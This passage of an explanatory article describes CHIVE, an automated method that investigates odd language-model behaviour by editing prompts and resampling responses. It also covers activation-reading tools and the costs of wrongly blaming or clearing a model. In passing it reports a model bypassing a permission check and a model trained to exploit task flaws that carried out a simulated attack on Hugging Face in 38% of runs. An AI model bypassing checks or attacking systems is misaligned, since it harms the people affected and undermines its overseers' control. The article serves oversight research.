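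### Automating the edits

For simpler behavior, language models can now do most of this work themselves. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues introduced CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It works as follows:

1. Run the model under study on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behavior and write a yes-or-no question that defines it.
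3. Let an investigating agent run 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the same yes-or-no question about every response.
4. Have a judge score how well the results support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short function that returns random numbers. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said they ran from 2 to 9. The inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b", the number of responses with the error fell from 26 of 30 to 1. Gemma could evidently do the arithmetic, but the names had given it a false belief about the code.

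Keeping the question fixed prevents the investigator from redefining the behavior after seeing the results. Karvonen and colleagues also automated two of the remedies for side effects. A model that wasn't shown the outcome described what each edit changed and flagged edits that changed several things. Another agent repeated the edit from a description to see whether the effect reappeared. Each filter kept about 90% of the cases, but the researchers treat only the measured effects as established, because many written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

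A thorough investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating models, and a run of 1,736 investigations cost about $3,300. A lighter version cost about 90 cents per investigation, or $26,000 for 28,330 investigations. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under study. They aren't a guide to the cost of investigating an agent that works for hours, since most responses were no longer than 500 tokens (a few hundred words).

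The lighter version used 10 responses per prompt, as did *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which reused CHIVE to make training data. This saves money but makes individual results much noisier. Suppose a behavior occurs half the time and an edit has no effect. With 10 responses before the edit and 10 after, the rate will appear to change by at least 50 percentage points about 4% of the time. With 30 before and 30 after, this happens about once in 7,000 tries.

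Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether reading a model's activations could replace some of these experiments. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior by at least 30 points. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools that turn activations into words or labeled features. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

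The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but not the link between them. A judge found that the tool that writes descriptions in ordinary language explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit affected the behavior. The predictor therefore has to guess the link, which it can do about as well from the transcript.

This matters for claims about what a model believed. In a post about the paper, Karvonen and colleagues discuss Anthropic's statement that a model saw its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. The statement is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it considered this illegitimate, and activations alone are weak evidence of that. The tools may still do better on more complex behavior such as concealment, but CHIVE tested them on simple cases with checkable causes, so the lack of improvement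 there isn't a good sign for harder cases.

Models can learn, to some extent, to predict how edits will affect them. After training on CHIVE's results, two models made much better predictions, about as good as those Opus 4.8 made from reading the same transcripts. In a further test with two small models, one trained on the other's results predicted that model's behavior as well as the model itself did. The training seems to have taught facts about how a model behaves rather than given the model special access to its own workings.

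### The cost of a wrong verdict

An investigation can also do harm by reaching the wrong conclusion. If a developer blames a model's goals when the instructions were at fault, the developer may retrain the model and leave the bad instructions in place for the next one. False alarms also make people less likely to act on real ones. If the developer wrongly clears the model, the developer may release an agent that will repeat the behavior where it does more damage. Anthropic came close to this kind of error in July, when it attributed its incidents mainly to the models' beliefs.

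These harms are rarely equal, so a developer shouldn't wait until a bad goal is more likely than not. Let p be the probability of a bad goal, C the harm from wrongly clearing the model and B the harm from wrongly blaming it. Precautions are worthwhile when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means when

p > B / (B + C)

If wrongly clearing the model is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10%. A precaution that causes little disruption, such as requiring approval for destructive commands, has a small B, so it makes sense at an even lower probability.

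Most completed investigations of odd behavior have found a less alarming explanation than the behavior first suggested. This may be because current models are mostly benign, but a method biased toward harmless explanations would produce the same results. The method needs testing on models known to have harmful goals.

Anthropic did part of this when it simulated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs, so the simulation could at least detect a model willing to attack.

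It didn't test whether investigators could work out the reason. To test that, someone could train one model to have a bad goal and another to have a false belief that leads to the same behavior, then give both to investigators who don't know which is which. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because narrow training often leaves obvious traces that naturally occurring behavior lacks, according to Karvonen and colleagues.
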